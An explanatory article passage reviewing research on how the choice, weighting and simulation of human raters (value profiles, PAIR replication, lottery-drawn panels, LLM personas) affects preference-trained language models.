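Differences between raters matter only if they change the finished system. Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings from each group being compared. Models trained on women's ratings produced slightly less toxic answers than models trained on men's, by about three and a half percentage points. Models trained on ratings from liberal or white raters scored about five points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on ratings from conservative or Black raters, respectively. These scores depend on whose idea of emotional awareness the scoring follows, so they don't show that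 liberal or white raters were better judges.

How the researchers combined conflicting ratings made a bigger difference. They prepared the toxicity ratings in five ways and compared the models trained on each version with untrained models.

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | −0.242 |
| Average the ratings | −0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | −0.158 |
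| Take the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Use only answers on which all raters agree | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 53% more than majority voting did (0.242 versus 0.158). Majority voting was barely better than using a single rater, as OpenAI did for most InstructGPT comparisons.

Part of the gain from keeping every rating could come from having more training data. Keeping them all leaves 5,475 toxicity ratings, whereas a majority vote leaves at most one label for each of the 1,761 answers. Requiring full agreement would leave only around 260 answers, so its poor result may have little to do with consensus. But averaging also leaves one label per answer, and it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. An average still reflects a strong objection from one of three raters, which a majority vote discards, so the disagreement was probably useful.

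This experiment measured toxicity, but a model can become less toxic without becoming more representative. If a third of raters see nothing wrong with an answer, a training method that suppresses all such answers doesn't represent those raters. The result supports keeping disagreement as a safety measure, but it doesn't show whether the trained models matched the spread of their raters' views.

### Grouping raters by what they value

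Demographic groups whose members disagree this much are a weak basis for assembling a pool. An alternative is to group people by how they rate. In *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025) had a language model read some of a rater's answers and write a short description of the values behind them, such as a high tolerance for offensive language. A second model used this *value profile* to predict the rater's other answers.

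The researchers then measured how much the profile improved the predictions. If P is the probability that the model gave to the answer the rater actually chose, the information in a profile is

average of −log P without the profile, minus average of −log P with it.

They calculated the same quantity for demographic details and for the raw answers. On the four largest datasets, profiles kept more than 70% of the information in the raw answers. Demographics usually added little, even when the model received all of them at once. The exception was an American opinion survey in which political affiliation was highly predictive. Profiles did better than demographics on the other four datasets that recorded both.

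To form clusters, Sorensen and colleagues searched 100 profiles for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's answers when each rater was assigned to the closest one. On the safety ratings in DICES, two clusters kept 60% of the usable information about raters and predicted ratings better than grouping by country did. One cluster's profile described tolerance of offensive language and a narrow definition of toxicity, and the other's described strong reactions to negativity and potential harm. With four clusters, every demographic group was spread almost evenly across them. Four clusters outperformed the best single demographic grouping on both the hate-speech data (religiosity) and the opinion survey (ideology).

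The comparison somewhat favours the clusters, because the researchers assigned raters to them using the raters' own answers, whereas demographic details are available before anyone rates anything. Still, a pool could match the census perfectly and contain far too many people who tolerate offensive language, and a demographic check would not reveal this. Censuses don't measure this tolerance, so correcting the imbalance would require asking a random sample of the public a few of the same rating questions.

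The clusters also recovered less of the information in the hate-speech ratings and in a set of moral judgements than in other material, so a few types of rater may not capture how people differ on every question.

### Copying the answers of missing raters

Developers who already have an unrepresentative pool may not want to recruit a new one. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) adapts post-stratification to training data. Its method, Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), duplicates the answers of under-represented raters.

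The method starts from the usual weights, which are each type's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose a population is half type A and half type B, but two thirds of the raters are type A. The weights are 0.5/0.667 = 0.75 for A and 0.5/0.333 = 1.5 for B. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer keeps one copy of each A answer and two of each B answer. The developer has to round any weights that don't come out as whole numbers.

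Eckman and colleagues tested this on 3,000 tweets. They started from real judgements of whether each tweet was offensive, then simulated two types of rater. Type A raters were 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the real raters to call a tweet offensive, and type B raters were more likely by the same amount. They trained classifiers on a balanced pool, two unbalanced pools, and a pool repaired with PAIR.

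Classifiers trained on unbalanced pools had worse calibration but almost the same accuracy. In this test, a model is well calibrated if the probability it gives that a tweet is offensive is close to the share of people who find it offensive. Accuracy depends only on whether the model gives the right yes-or-no label. With unbalanced pools, calibration got worse the more the two types of rater differed. The repaired pool did about as well as the balanced one.

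A developer who checks only whether a model picks the majority's answer can miss most of the damage done by an unrepresentative rater pool. Suppose a population is split evenly between types A and B, and a tweet offends 40% of type A and everyone of type B, so 70% of the population finds it offensive. In a pool that is two thirds type A, the share falls to 60%. The majority answer is the same in both groups, so an accuracy test detects no problem. But a reward model trained on the pool's split would learn a reward gap of 0.41 between the two answers, less than half the 0.85 it would learn from the population's split.

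PAIR had less success with hate speech. It didn't improve calibration across the full set of tweets, perhaps because raters applied the label so rarely, but it did help on the tweets that split people most evenly.

The simulation also tested the method under ideal conditions. The researchers knew every rater's type and each type's exact share of the population, and the type B raters in the pool were typical of type B. In practice, a developer would have to use recorded traits such as age and education, which predict ratings poorly. Copying a rater's answer also adds no new information about the rest of that rater's group.

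### Drawing a panel by lottery

Sana and colleagues tested whether a more representative rater pool changes how a chatbot behaves. They used the 1,394 PRISM raters with usable comparisons and set quotas to match American adults on seven traits: ethnicity, religion, marital status, education, employment, gender and age. Each category had to come within 10% of its target, so a group that makes up 20% of the population could fill 18% to 22% of the panel. The largest panel that met all the quotas had 145 members.

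Many panels of 145 would satisfy the quotas. The LEXIMIN algorithm, which organisers of citizens' assemblies also use, sets up a lottery among them. It gives the rater least likely to be selected the highest possible chance, then does the same for the next least likely, and so on. Two people with the same recorded traits have the same chance of selection.

The researchers trained one model on a single panel drawn from this lottery. They trained another on all 1,394 raters, weighting each by their chance of selection, and compared both with a model trained on all the raters without these weights. They tested the models on 75 principles that a sample of Americans had helped to write. GPT-5.2 generated 40 questions about each principle and ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it.

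The panel's model won 61.8% of comparisons against the model trained on all raters, and the weighted model won 52.0%. The panel's model also won 57.6% of comparisons against one trained on PRISM's American sample of 230 raters. These results suggest that 145 well-chosen raters can be more useful than nearly ten times as many self-selected ones.

But the gap between the panel and the weighting is hard to explain by representation alone. Let L_i be the average training error on rater i's comparisons and π_i the rater's chance of selection. Training on a panel minimises the sum of L_i over its members, divided by 145. Averaged over every panel the lottery might draw, this becomes

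(1/145) × Σ_i π_i L_i,

which is exactly what the weighted model minimises. The weighted model therefore pursues the same demographic targets as the panel does on average, yet it gained two points over an even split where the panel gained almost twelve.

One possible reason is that this panel happened to suit the test. Sana and colleagues drew only one panel, and their confidence interval of 60.2% to 63.4% doesn't include the variation between panels. Another possible reason is the amount of training data, because all the models were trained for the same number of steps. The panel's model went through its 5,737 comparisons about 20 times, while the model trained on everyone went through 57,750 comparisons twice. When the researchers retrained the models with smaller datasets for fewer steps, the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank slightly. Training several models on random groups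 of 145 raters, without quotas, would be a more direct check, but the main comparison doesn't include any such models.

The panel had American quotas, but only 56 of its 145 members were recorded as US raters, and 27 were from the United Kingdom. Someone from another country can fill an American quota for age or religion without sharing American views. The study also doesn't show that Americans would prefer the panel's chatbot, because an AI model judged the answers.

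### Asking the public

The 75 principles came from Collective Constitutional AI, a project that asked members of the public to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. According to Sana and colleagues, about 1,000 American adults recruited to be broadly representative in age, gender, income and region took part. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Participants cast about 38 votes each on average, but the average statement received only about 34. If the votes on a typical statement came from 34 randomly chosen people, the margin of error would be up to 17 percentage points. A project with 1,000 participants can still depend on a small pool for each decision, though an error of that size would not change the result for statements with overwhelming support.

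*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) presents Meta's Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of answers, so researchers can study how opinion divides on a single item.

The team also separately surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries, nationally representative on traits such as age, gender, education and region, and found a problem that no choice of raters can fix. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice or help with writing, and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, the researchers had written or edited three of the answers to differ on one of the two dimensions of the Inglehart-Welzel map. One dimension runs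 from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

People in every country varied widely in which answers they chose, but the 21 language models' own answers in English were almost all secular and self-expressive. That position matched only 41% of people's scores. When a model produced four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer. The set of options limits what any pool can express, as it does in a forced choice between two victims. A devout rater who sees four secular answers can only choose the least bad one, so a developer who trains on that choice does not learn which answer the rater wanted.

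Some of the variation among people is noise. Each participant judged only about seven requests on each dimension, so even people who picked at random would have had different scores, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' scores averaged many more answers, which makes the models look more uniform than people. But this difference in noise can't explain why the models so rarely produced a traditional answer.

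When Zhang and colleagues prompted one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%. Training methods that had failed to learn traditional or security-minded preferences from PRISM's original answers then did much better. Every study that reuses PRISM, including the one with the lottery, is limited because even a perfectly representative panel would have chosen from answers that mostly expressed one set of values.

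### Simulated raters

If hiring representative raters is expensive, a developer might ask a language model to simulate them. The developer tells the model that it is, for example, a 60-year-old conservative woman, and treats its judgements as hers. The Moral Machine is a good test of this method because the real groups' answers are known.

In *Exploring Persona-Dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2025) gave 10,000 driving dilemmas to GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 under pairs of opposite personas, such as progressive and conservative. They calculated the nine AMCEs for each persona and measured how far apart they were within each pair. Among real visitors to the Moral Machine website, progressives and conservatives gave similar answers, and the largest differences were by age and gender. GPT-4o's answers differed most by far between the political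 personas. It favoured people of high status under the conservative persona and people of low status under the progressive one, although no demographic group of real visitors had favoured people of low status.

The simulated raters were also far from the people they were supposed to represent. Without a persona, GPT-4o's nine AMCEs were at a distance of 0.852 from those of human visitors overall, equivalent to an error of about 0.28 on every attribute (0.852/√9). For comparison, the gap between the highest and lowest countries on age is about 0.3. A random pool of 40 people, each giving two answers per attribute, would typically be off by no more than about 0.13. Personas didn't reliably help. In eight of 14 cases, GPT-4o with a persona was further from the matching human group than GPT-4o without one was from visitors overall.

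The mix of dilemmas may have differed from the original, which can change an AMCE even if preferences stay the same. These models are also old (the newest is from May 2024), and a current one might do better. But *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) found a related problem when it tested 23 open-weight models on tweets, comments and emails that 971 people had rated for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness.

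They compared full distributions of ratings, because two groups can have the same average and still disagree. In one example, four men all gave a comment one of two ratings near the middle of the five-point scale. Of four women, two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle, and one found it very offensive. The averages were identical. The researchers' score for how well a model matches a group is

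similarity = 1 − (average number of steps that ratings must move)/4,

where the steps are those needed to turn the model's distribution into the group's. The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if the two sit at opposite ends of the scale. When a Llama model received the instruction to answer as a woman, it put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all" and scored 0.67. Answering as a man, it scored 0.91.

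Models with no persona matched white, college-educated raters best and matched men and women almost equally well. Models without instruction training matched white raters better than Black raters by 0.089, a gap equivalent to moving more than a third of all ratings by one step. The gap was about half as large among instruction-trained models.

Adding a demographic profile moved the models towards majority groups and away from minority groups, most strongly on offensiveness. Profiles that combined two traits made this worse. The average change across all groups was small for instruction-trained models, so a developer who looked only at the average would have missed this shift. With about six ratings per text, a minority group's distribution often depends on one or two people, so any model would find it hard to match. Occhipinti and colleagues checked their group comparisons with reference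 groups of similar density and with a measure that doesn't depend on how spread out the ratings are.

Other evidence points the same way. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025), two of five models playing demographic groups ended up further from the groups' real opinions than a random baseline did. The value profiles of Sorensen and colleagues are more promising, since they draw on a real person's past ratings. But when the researchers used 100 profiles to predict how often real raters would agree about an item, the predictions explained less than 20% of the variation. (With only about five raters per item, the actual rate of agreement was itself a rough estimate.)

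These results also affect how far the experiments with human raters can be trusted, because several of them relied on AI judges. GPT-4o-mini scored the toxicity of the models that Ali and colleagues trained, and agreed with human experts 85% of the time. GPT-4o classified the values in the answers that Zhang and colleagues collected, and was 80% to 91% accurate on answers the researchers had already labelled. For the lottery study, Sana and colleagues had GPT-5.2 rank each set of answers five times and found substantial agreement between the rankings. Random error by the judge is therefore unlikely to explain the panel's success, but the rankings would also have agreed if the judge had consistently favoured one group's values.
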